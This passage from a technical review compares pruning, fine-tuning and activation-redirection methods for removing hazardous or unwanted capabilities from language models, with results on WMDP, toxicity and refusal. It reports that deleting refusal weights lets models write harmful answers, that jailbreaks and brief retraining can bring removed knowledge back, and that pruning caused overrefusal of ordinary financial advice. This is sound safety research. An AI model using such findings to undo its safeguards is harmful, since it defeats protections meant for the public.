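| Refuses to explain why a request is harmful | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |
| Quality of its explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Labels harmful requests as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Labels harmless requests as harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that the ability to understand harm largely survives pruning and is only hidden by refusals. The quality of the explanations supports this. In normal use, however, the hidden ability would be of little help to a content moderator, because the pruned models refuse nearly every request for an explanation. The Llama model also wrongly flagged about a third of harmless requests even when it could not refuse, so refusals do not account for all of the damage to recognition.

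The increase in refusals to give ordinary financial advice is another case of unwanted spread. Orgad and colleagues chose financial advice because alignment training teaches models to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so legitimate advice is closely related to the target. Standard tests of general ability would probably miss this damage, because few of their questions closely resemble requests a model should refuse.

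Pruning can affect a neighbouring ability in opposite ways in different models. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for explaining harm, the quality of Qwen2.5-14B's explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.7, and its harmfulness score rose from 0.17 to 0.51. They suggest that some of those weights also support refusal. In Llama, the same procedure lowered the harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.03, mainly because the model could no longer write coherently about harmful subjects. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions hardly changed.

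For any two of these abilities, the lists of top-ranked weights shared less than 3.3 percent of the weights on either list. Neither the unwanted damage nor its direction would have been easy to predict from the lists, so researchers need to test the neighbouring abilities directly.

### Coding and language comprehension

The evidence on transfer is much more limited for ordinary skills. After trying to remove Python coding using the short problems in MBPP, Li and colleagues also tested the resulting model on MBPP+, which adds about 35 times as many test cases to catch programs that pass the original checks by luck. They describe this second test as a measure of how robust the removal is.

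MBPP+ is a stricter test of the same kind of problem as MBPP, not really an unseen domain. It could confirm that a model had kept its coding ability, because a correct program has to pass more checks. But it adds little evidence that a model has lost that ability, because a program that fails the original checks will normally fail the additional ones too. Testing for that loss would require problems that look different from the forget set, such as repairing an existing program or writing one in another programming language.

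Their experiment on human languages has a better design. They took MLQA, a reading comprehension test in seven languages, and tried to make Llama-3-8b lose one language at a time while keeping the other six. They measured the change in all seven after each attempt, which gives a grid of 49 results. Each row has one intended loss and six possible side effects. The grid would show, for example, whether forgetting Spanish also harmed German, which an average over the other six languages could hide.

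The grid covers Li and colleagues' two alternatives to pruning, Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection. Neither deletes neurons, so the grid isn't evidence about how cleanly pruning can remove a language. The translation experiments give some reason to expect difficulty, because the experts that Martin and colleagues kept for different languages overlapped so much. But those were the experts most useful for translation, and a method that looks for experts specific to one language might find different ones.

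### What should fall together

Whether an effect that spreads to other domains counts as success depends on what the researcher wanted to remove. Orgad and colleagues were interested in harmful answers of every kind, so they hoped that pruning based on malware would also reduce hate speech. A company that wanted to block malware but let its users write violent fiction might regard the same measured spread as damage.

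The ratio $T$ needs the same care. In the language test, the other languages were part of the target, so a ratio near 1 was good. When Dong and colleagues deleted the science-specific experts, the other fields were supposed to survive, so a low ratio was good. The science score fell by 17 percent and the coding score by 3.6 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.2. Researchers have to decide which domains belong to the target before looking at the results. Otherwise it is too easy to present any result as a success, by calling a drop "generalisation" or a surviving skill "preserved".

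A full test of whether removal transfers would use three groups of unseen data. The first would contain new examples of the target capability, on which performance should fall about as far as it does on the calibration data. The second would cover closely related capabilities that the researcher wants to keep, and the third would cover unrelated ones. Orgad and colleagues come closest to this. They test other types of harm for the first group, financial advice and explanations of harm for the second, and their general benchmarks for the third.

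For coding, the first group might contain programming languages that were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. If pruning based on Python exercises also removed the ability to write Java, that would suggest it had affected something general about programming. If the model could still write Java, the pruning might have removed only the patterns of Python, and a user could get around it by asking for Java and translating the result. The experiments on removing coding ability described so far don't include this test, since even Pochinkov and Schoots, who tried to remove only Python, protected the other programming languages.

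## How pruning compares with fine-tuning and unlearning

Most methods for removing a capability train the model further instead of deleting parts of it. Training repeatedly measures performance on the forget and retain sets and uses each measurement to choose the next small change. Training-free pruning measures importance once, or a few times between cuts, and can't repair damage by adjusting the remaining weights. It is simpler, but one would expect it to be less precise. Only a few studies have compared the two directly, and their results are closer than this difference suggests.

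### What the training methods optimise

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the model's average loss $L$ on some text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set $F$. Nothing limits how high the loss can go, so the model can end up writing nonsense about everything. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set $R$, and so minimises

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L(R) - L(F)$$

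Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced in 2024, slows the ascent as forgetting progresses. It compares the probability of an unwanted answer under the current model, $p_\theta$, with its probability under the original model, $p_0$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

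The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are the same. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, so examples the model has mostly forgotten have less effect on further changes. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers usually add a term for the retain set.

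Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Jin and colleagues used as their cleanup step, ignores the model's answers and works on its internal states. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the state for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $h_0(t)$ the same state in the original model, and $u$ a fixed random direction of length 1. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\Bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

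The first term pushes every state for unwanted text towards the same meaningless point, at distance $c$ from zero. The second keeps the states for other text where they were. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Subtracting a task vector takes a less direct route. The researcher first fine-tunes the model to be better at the unwanted behaviour, for example by training it on toxic comments. The change in the weights is the task vector, and the researcher subtracts a multiple of it from the original model:

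$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_0)$$

### Toxic comments

Pochinkov and Schoots compared selective pruning with task vectors on GPT2-Large, an older OpenAI model with 774 million weights. They deleted attention neurons in steps of 0.5 percent until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, matching the rise from the task vector. This removed 6.5 percent of the attention neurons. In each test, they counted how many of 1,000 comments generated by the model were toxic.

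| | Toxic comments | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 4.8% → 0.8% | 0.06 → 0.01 | 16.4 → 16.9 |
| Pruning | 3.5% → 0.3% | 0.08 → 0.02 | 18.0 → 18.5 |

The starting scores differ because Pochinkov and Schoots measured the second row themselves and quoted the first from the 2022 paper that introduced task vectors. Both rows use the same model, so the gap of 1.6 points of perplexity must come from how the two teams tested it. The gap is about three times the rise in perplexity that the experiment was trying to match.

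Pruning removed 91 percent of the toxic comments and the task vector removed 83 percent, but pruning reduced mean toxicity by only 75 percent, compared with 83 percent for the task vector. The counts are also small. If the task vector had removed 83 percent from pruning's lower starting point, it would have left about six toxic comments in 1,000, compared with three for pruning, and that difference could easily be chance. I read this as a draw, which is still a good result for a method that does no training.

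They also pruned Llama-2-7B, deleting 0.5 percent of each kind of neuron. Toxic comments fell from 1.5 percent to none, perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 7.94, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 33.6 to 33.0 percent. They didn't test any competing methods on this model, and they used a different prompt because the model was less toxic to begin with. The margin for error was also narrow, since a second cut of the same size made the model collapse.

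### Removing an image class

The widest direct comparison is on images. Pochinkov and Schoots took a vision transformer that sorts CIFAR-100 pictures into 100 classes and removed its ability to recognise one of them. It is practical to retrain this classifier from scratch without that class, which gives the task a clear standard of success.

The comparison covers pruning and five other methods. Plain fine-tuning continues training on only the 99 classes to be kept. The "incompetent teacher" method trains the model to imitate an untrained one on the forget set. UNSIR and amnesiac unlearning also involve training. Selective synaptic dampening needs no training and is closely related to pruning, since it shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the forget set.

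The last measure in the table is the success of a membership-inference attack, which tests whether the forgotten pictures were in the training data. The ideal score is the retrained model's, because a lower score can itself be a sign that something was removed. Each cell gives the result for rockets, then for mushrooms.

| Method | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Membership inference |
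|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.8 / 89.8 | 93.9 / 94.7 | 98.6 / 92.8 |
| Retraining (quoted) | 90.1 / 90.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.5 / 85.3 | 60.1 / 70.8 | 1.2 / 0.8 |
| Incompetent teacher | 87.6 / 87.5 | 0.0 / 44.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| UNSIR | 84.0 / 83.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.6 / 8.6 |
| Amnesiac | 86.4 / 86.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.4 / 1.2 |
| Synaptic dampening | 88.9 / 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
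| Selective pruning | 89.4 / 89.5 | 0.0 / 3.0 | 3.8 / 2.8 |

Pruning preserved the other classes best and came within 0.7 points of retraining. Synaptic dampening was second, so the two methods that don't train the model did the least damage. Pruning was slightly less thorough at removing mushrooms. It left 3 percent accuracy on that class, and its membership score was further from the retrained model's than the scores of most other methods. Fine-tuning on the other classes was the least effective at forgetting, which shows that a model doesn't quickly lose a skill when training no longer includes it.

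Removing a class of pictures from an image classifier is much easier than removing a capability from a language model. The classifier has a separate output for each class, and rockets have little in common with most of the other 99 classes. A language model has no separate output for coding, which also shares a great deal with the model's other capabilities.

### Pruning on the WMDP benchmark

Recent work on unlearning in language models relies heavily on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), it has 3,668 four-choice questions and texts to use as forget and retain sets. A successful method should bring accuracy on the questions down to about 25 percent, the score for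 guessing, without lowering the model's MMLU score.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2025 pruning method, LLM-Eraser, with RMU and NPO on this benchmark. LLM-Eraser serves as a baseline for the paper's own method. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, the average score over the three hazardous subjects fell from 52.6 percent to 25.8 with LLM-Eraser, 28.6 with RMU and 31.2 with NPO. LLM-Eraser also kept the most general knowledge. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.6 to 57.0 with LLM-Eraser, 56.1 with RMU and 55.0 with NPO.

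Pruning scores best in the table, but the result can't be credited to training-free pruning because Zhang and colleagues describe LLM-Eraser only as selective pruning, without saying whether it also trains the model. The table is also unusually tidy, with each of its nine methods beating the one listed before it on all three subjects and on MMLU. In other studies, methods gain on one measure and lose on another. In a companion test on physics, law and economics, the LLM-Eraser model scored 18 to 19 percent on the material it was meant to forget. A model that had only lost the knowledge should score about 25 percent, so the lower score suggests that the LLM-Eraser model was avoiding right answers or failing to give valid ones.

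The lead is also small compared with the differences between studies. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) report results for the same model. The table gives accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, with MMLU in brackets.

| Study | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU | LLM-Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
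| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | 26.2 (48.6) | 33.1 (53.1) | 28.2 (57.1) | – |
| Diamant and colleagues | – | 32.5 (42.3) | 30.4 (57.6) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | 29.6 (55.0) | 27.1 (56.1) | 25.1 (57.0) |

RMU's score varies by more than three points between studies, and NPO's MMLU score by almost 13. The original model also scored 41.8 percent on these questions in one study and 45.8 percent in another. A two-point lead in a single study, with no estimate of chance variation for the baselines, doesn't establish that pruning is better. No study appears to have compared training-free pruning, such as Pochinkov and Schoots's method, with RMU or NPO on WMDP.

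Zhang and colleagues propose a method that lies between pruning and fine-tuning. They use activation multiplied by gradient to select 1 percent of the feed-forward neurons in each layer, then train a gate for each selected neuron while the model's own weights stay fixed. A gate is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far to suppress the neuron.

| How they selected the neurons | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU |
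|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| At random | 30.1 | 56.9 |
| By activation size | 27.4 | 57.0 |
| By activation and gradient | 24.4 | 57.7 |

Training the gates on randomly chosen neurons achieved about four fifths of the drop, and choosing the neurons well added the rest. In pruning experiments, random deletion has almost no selective effect. If this result holds up, training can make up for a poor choice of neurons, while pruning depends entirely on a good one. The results of Jin and colleagues also suggest this, since RMU alone removed far more hazardous knowledge than deleting the experts they had moved it into.

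### Damage that MMLU misses

MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so a model could forget all of microbiology and its score would barely change. Diamant and colleagues therefore wrote 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity on topics close to the hazardous ones. They tested five training methods on two models. The table gives some of the biology results.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Safe, closely related biology |
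|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 47 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 26 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 49.0 | 36 |

On Zephyr, RMU cost one point on MMLU and 51 on the related questions. None of the methods removed the hazardous biology and kept most of the safe biology. The best at keeping it was a simplified version of NPO on Zephyr, which scored 67 on the safe questions but still answered 46 percent of the hazardous ones. (Diamant and colleagues also tried to extract the removed knowledge with jailbreaks, and often succeeded.)

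I suspect the safe questions exaggerate the damage somewhat. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be at doctoral level, yet Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly before unlearning. Questions that a model of this size never gets wrong either are easier than intended or contain clues to the answer, such as one choice that is longer than the others. If they contain clues, part of the drop could come from losing the ability to use them. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

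Some of the unlearned models may also have stopped answering properly. When Diamant and colleagues preceded each test question with other hazardous biology questions and their answers, four of the five methods on Llama scored either 24.67 or 24.74 percent. Such similar scores suggest that the models chose the same letter for almost every question, since models with different gaps in their knowledge would be unlikely to match so closely.

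Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for side effects inside the model. For each weight $i$ they measured how sensitive the loss on a body of text $C$ is to that weight, by averaging the squared gradient over the texts. They then compared this list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2, \qquad \text{shift}(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C) - F'(C)\rVert}{\lVert F(C)\rVert}$$

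They measured the shift on hazardous text, on safe text from the same fields, and on general text. A precise method should produce a large shift on the hazardous text and small shifts on the other two. The table shows four of the twelve methods they tried on Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show what share of its original accuracy the model lost.

| Method | Shift, hazardous | Shift, related | Shift, general | Accuracy lost, hazardous | Accuracy lost, related |
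|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 48% | 28% |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 29% | 16% |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 55% | 59% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 55% | 57% |

The two simplest methods reduced hazardous knowledge to the level of guessing by damaging the whole model. Of the twelve methods, only RMU clearly shifted the model and did so most on hazardous text, though the error margins for hazardous and related text overlap. NPO shifted the model twice as much on related text as on the text it targeted. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found a similar contrast in chemistry knowledge, which nobody had tried to remove from the models it tested. RMU left that knowledge roughly unchanged, while the NPO models tended to lose some of it.

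The internal measure is hard to interpret, though. Across the twelve methods, the gap in shift between hazardous and related text barely correlated (−0.13) with the gap in lost accuracy. The measured shift also depended on the model: RMU had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr it changed related text at least as much as hazardous text. Ataee and Triantafillou present the shift as a reason to test a model further, not as a prediction of what it has lost.

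Neither evaluation includes a pruning method, so the competing methods have been tested more rigorously for side effects than pruning has. They did badly, and pruning might do as badly. When Orgad and colleagues tested related abilities, they found refusals of ordinary requests for financial advice that their standard tests would not have revealed.

### Redirecting activations without training

Pruning is no longer the only training-free option. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leave the weights alone and change the model's internal states while it runs. Their method, GUARD-IT, works as follows:

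1. A small separate model turns each document in the forget set into a list of numbers that represents its topic, and a clustering algorithm groups similar documents.
2. The language model reads the documents once. The method stores its average internal state for each group, taken from a layer in the first quarter of the model, and its average state for the retain set.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the small model compares its topic with each group. If none is similar enough, the language model runs normally.
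4. Otherwise the method averages the stored states of the matching groups, removes the part that points in the same direction as the retain set's average, and subtracts a fraction of what is left from the current state.

A final step restores the state's original length. If $h$ is the current state, $v$ the unwanted direction (scaled to the typical length of a state) and $\alpha$ the fraction, the new state is

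$$h' = (h - \alpha v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha v\rVert}$$

For example, take $h = (3, 4)$, $v = (0, 5)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. Subtracting $\alpha v$ from $h$ gives $(3, 3)$, which has length 4.24 instead of 5. Rescaling to the original length gives about $(3.54, 3.54)$, so the state has turned away from the unwanted direction without shrinking. This avoids the layer normalisation problem that probably made Llama-2-7B collapse when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned it.

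On Zephyr, GUARD-IT lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent and on MMLU from 58.9 to 58.1 percent. Turani and colleagues quote 28.2 and 57.5 percent for RMU. They tested mostly on TOFU, a benchmark for forgetting facts about invented authors, where they compared GUARD-IT with 16 other methods on three Llama models. GUARD-IT was the only method that made the models forget these facts in every case while preserving general ability and readable text, although a training method called UNDIAL gave a better balance on the largest model.

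Turani and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of the topic check from that of the rotation. They kept the check but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. On a scale where higher means more forgetting, the refusing model scored 0.13 and the rotated one 0.68. The refusing model still assigned a high probability to the answers it was meant to forget, so the rotation changes more than whether the model answers, and goes further than Key Space Detection, which only blocks the reply.

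The topic check also protects unrelated prompts, and it responded to only about 1 percent of them. But it would probably respond to many of the safe questions that Diamant and colleagues wrote about the same topic, because it places texts on one topic close together whatever their purpose. Turani and colleagues didn't test this.

### Training a model so that knowledge can be deleted later

Pruning fails when a capability shares its neurons with others, and a developer can try to prevent that during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the knowledge they may want to delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of training text differently:

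| Training text | What the model uses | What the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Everything | Only the reserved parts |
| Labelled as wanted | Everything except the reserved parts | Only the other parts |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Everything | Everything |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parts to zero. The method in the second row includes training without them, which prepares the model for their removal. Wybitul and colleagues used the same kind of training to vary entanglement.

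In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and then removed biology. They compared their method with data filtering, which leaves the unwanted articles out of training. A weak filter dropped articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their method left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. It preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter, but less than the weak one. General knowledge declined slightly, as much as if the model had been trained with about 5 percent less computing.

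Reserving parts of a model for a capability during training, then deleting them, can work better than filtering the training data when labels are imperfect. An article about a chemist may contain some biology, and if a filter misses it, the model learns from it in full. Shilov and colleagues tested the deletion method by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Training on the labelled text had concentrated Spanish in the reserved parts, so the unlabelled text mostly changed those parts too. Leakage into the rest of the model shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

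The deletion also seems more thorough than unlearning after training, since restoring the biology knowledge took about seven times as much further training as it did after RMU. But these models are thousands of times smaller than current ones and too weak for a test like WMDP, so all the results measure loss on text rather than accuracy on questions. The developer also has to choose what to remove before training begins.

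Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds a separate module for each of several capabilities, so a developer can switch each one on or off. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to models with up to 32 billion weights by directing what the model learns into small add-on modules while the original weights stay fixed. This can confine behaviour learned in later training to the modules, but it can't move knowledge the original model already has into them.

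### Cost, data and risks

The methods differ in what they require and in how a developer can undo them.

| Method | What it requires | How the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective pruning | Samples of unwanted and wanted text | Put the deleted weights back |
| Task vector | Examples of the unwanted behaviour, and fine-tuning | Add the vector back |
| NPO and RMU | Both kinds of text, and fine-tuning | Return to a saved copy |
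| GUARD-IT | Both kinds of text, and control of the running model | Delete the stored directions |
| Selective gradient masking | Labels for some of the training data, and training from scratch | Keep a copy from before the deletion |

Only GUARD-IT leaves the knowledge in the weights by design, so it suits companies that run a model on their own computers, as Turani and colleagues say. With the other methods, the developer can restore the capability from a saved copy, but people who receive only the edited model need another way to restore it.

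Pruning takes little compute, but nobody has shown that it takes much less than the alternatives. Pochinkov and Schoots ran their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. They didn't time the alternatives, but cite an estimate that fine-tuning and similar methods take 2 to 9 percent as much compute as retraining. That percentage isn't very informative for a large language model, because its original training used vastly more text than any forget set contains. In the times Zhang and colleagues recorded, training the gates took 0.3 hours on a machine with eight processors, while finding the neurons took about two hours. Turani and colleagues needed between 1 and 11 minutes on one processor to prepare their directions.

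Pruning has no clear advantage in its data requirements either. Pochinkov and Schoots point out that their method works only if a dataset captures the capability, and the same is true of nearly all the alternatives. Selective gradient masking needs far more labelling than the others, though it tolerates more labelling errors.

Pochinkov and Schoots also expect pruning to be harder to misuse than fine-tuning, but a later experiment contradicts this. With fine-tuning methods, someone can make a model more toxic by adding a toxicity vector instead of subtracting it. Pruning can weaken a capability but not teach one, so they think it is unlikely to produce a model more harmful than the original. However, when Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that Qwen2.5-14B used to explain why requests are harmful, its harmfulness score tripled. Pruning can't add knowledge, but it can remove whatever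 was keeping the model from using the knowledge it has.

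## Whether the capability is erased or only blocked

A model can fail a test on knowledge it still stores. It may refuse to answer, or answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. An edit may also have broken one link between the stored knowledge and the output, so that a different prompt or a little training brings the answers back. Even a score below chance, like LLM-Eraser's on physics, law and economics, can be a sign of surviving knowledge, since a model may need some trace of the right answers to choose them less often than random guessing would.

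*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) shows mathematically how a model can store a fact that doesn't show in its output. A model computes its logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens, by multiplying its hidden state (the list of numbers representing the current token) by an output matrix. If a change to the hidden state adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities stay the same.

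Suppose the only possible answers are 2004 and 2005, and one entry of the hidden state is +1 when the right answer is 2005 and −1 when it is 2004. An output matrix that multiplies this entry by 0 for "2004" and by 3 for "2005" will favour the right answer. If training changes the two weights to 3 and 3, both scores rise or fall together, and the entry no longer affects the answer. It still holds the right year, though, and a different output matrix could read it. The general result is

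$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The left side is how much the output $Z$ reveals about a fact $S$, given the preceding text $C$. On the right, $\mu_S$ is how far the fact moves the hidden state along some direction, and $\varepsilon$ is how unequally the output matrix treats different tokens along that direction. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about the fact, however strongly the hidden state encodes it. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions about noise and shows only that such hiding is possible, so experiments are needed to determine whether a real method hides knowledge this way.

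### What relearning and probing can establish

Researchers can use two kinds of test that go beyond checking the edited model's answers. In a relearning test, they train the edited model briefly and measure how much of the capability returns. In a probing test, they train a separate, usually small model, called a probe, to read information from the edited model's hidden states.

A capable model can learn new things quickly, so quick relearning doesn't prove that the edited model still had the knowledge. Testing for this requires a control model that never had the capability but is otherwise about as able. Both models get the same retraining, and the control's final score is subtracted from the edited model's. Suppose the edited model rises from 25 to 60 percent. If the control reaches only 35 percent, something that the edit left behind accounts for the 25-point difference. If the control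 also reaches 60 percent, the test gives no evidence that any knowledge survived.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) describes training such a control from scratch as the ideal standard, but one that researchers can rarely afford. A cheaper option is to use invented facts, which no existing model has been trained on. Another is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. Learning one person's phone number can't teach a model another person's, so if the model then produces the second number, it must have still stored that number or guessed it.

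Retraining a model on part of the removed material and testing it on the rest works poorly for skills, because practice in writing some programs makes a model better at writing others. Most pruning experiments on removal target skills, so they need, more than most unlearning studies do, a control model that never had the skill. Michaud and colleagues came close to having such a control in their puzzle experiment, because they retrained the networks too briefly for one to learn the puzzle from scratch.

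Negative results are also hard to interpret. If a capability doesn't return after further training, other training data or a higher learning rate might still have restored it. A failed probe shows only that this type of probe couldn't extract the information. When a probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information from which it can compute the answer, but the model may not use that information, and a large probe may have learned some of the answers during its own training.

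### Retraining pruned models

Pochinkov and Schoots expected selective pruning to be more likely than other methods of controlling a model to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They suggested testing this with an existing measure, the anamnesis index, which measures how much retraining a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set. They didn't run the test because retraining language models takes a lot of compute. Their results show that accuracy on code fell, but not how hard it would be to restore.

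Orgad and colleagues retrained their pruned models on a small set of harmful requests and answers. This largely restored the models' ability to write harmful answers, as measured by their usual classifier. But when they read the answers, they found that the classifier often scored them too high. A retrained model could imitate the layout and vocabulary of a harmful answer without including anything useful. Asked to design a tool for generating fake business reviews, the retrained unpruned model wrote a full specification, which the classifier scored 0.95. The retrained pruned model gave a name and a one-line description, which scored 0.81.

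The researchers had another language model rate how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median for the retrained unpruned models was 9 in all three cases. The pruned models gave more answers that scored between 1 and 4. Some of these were vague or stopped early, and one condemned an atrocity that the model was asked to praise.

Pruning therefore had a lasting effect, but a modest one compared with its effect before retraining. The comparison with retrained unpruned models shows how much pruning still reduced the capability, but measuring how much knowledge survived would require a control that had never been able to write such answers. Much of the knowledge almost certainly survived, since B-TAP spares the weights that ordinary tasks need.

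These results also do not show where the restored ability is located. Further training can change individual weights that a researcher has set to zero, but if the researcher has removed whole neurons, the ability can return only through other neurons. These would likely be neurons that already respond to related text, and the restored ability would then be harder to find using the original list of important neurons.

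### Producing harm and recognising it

Orgad and colleagues have another reason to think that pruning disrupts the production of harmful answers more than the underlying knowledge. Once they prevented the pruned models from refusing, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, though less reliably than before.

Deleting weights that support refusal had the opposite effect. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 85 percent to between 6 and 11 percent, and the model could still write harmful answers, but its ability to reason about harm deteriorated. After a larger deletion of this kind, Qwen2.5-14B explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. The average quality of its explanations fell from 5.0 to 2.4 out of 5.

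Refusal is also concentrated in fewer layers than the ability to give harmful answers. Deleting the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16 percent of the total, worked as well as deleting them everywhere, but no such narrow band existed for harmful answers. Refusal therefore behaves like a gate in front of that ability. Pruning that only strengthened refusal would be easy to undo, but pruning reduced harmful answers even when the models couldn't refuse.

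The surviving explanations are weaker evidence about detailed knowledge, because someone can explain why malware is dangerous without being able to write any. To find out whether the pruned models retained the details, a researcher would have to ask for the same technical facts in a harmless context or look for them in the hidden states.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

Removal methods are hard to judge partly because nobody knows where a normal model stores a given fact. An importance score can't be used to find the location, because the score is one of the things being tested. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location before the model learns the fact.

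Boglioni and colleagues trained two open OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and records of invented people, which included details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the records into six groups. In most of the model, each group's text could change only its own 5 percent of the weights, chosen at random, while ordinary text could change every weight. With 1 or 2 percent per group, the models did not memorise enough. Three of the groups served as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

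They tested SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and two methods that first try to locate the knowledge, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. For comparison, they also tested an "oracle" that trained only the weights known to hold the forgotten records. The localisation score in the table is the probability that a method's changes single out a randomly chosen weight from the forgotten groups more strongly than one from outside them. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The other columns give the share of answer tokens the smaller model still got right when the target was email addresses.

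| Method | Forgotten addresses | Retained facts | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO appears successful when judged by the model's answers, but it changed the weights that stored the targeted knowledge only slightly more than other weights. On the larger model, it also lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle changed them by less than two points.

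LACUNA places the planted weights at random, which may make the task harder than it is in a normal model. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole components to edit, but every component holds about the same share of the planted weights, so no choice is better than another. The methods could still have picked out the right weights within the components they edited, but when Boglioni and colleagues checked this, the scores did not improve.

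Boglioni and colleagues tested how much of the removed information could return by training each edited model on data about other people whose records it had memorised. They then asked about each of the 100 forgotten people up to 200 times, and counted a leak if the right detail appeared even once. The models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. They conclude that precise targeting makes removal more robust.

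The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the test as well as the oracle did, even though its localisation was near random. Some of the leaked email addresses may also be guesses, since email addresses are often based on people's names and the model had 200 attempts. Running the same test on a model that had never seen the records would show how many addresses it could guess.

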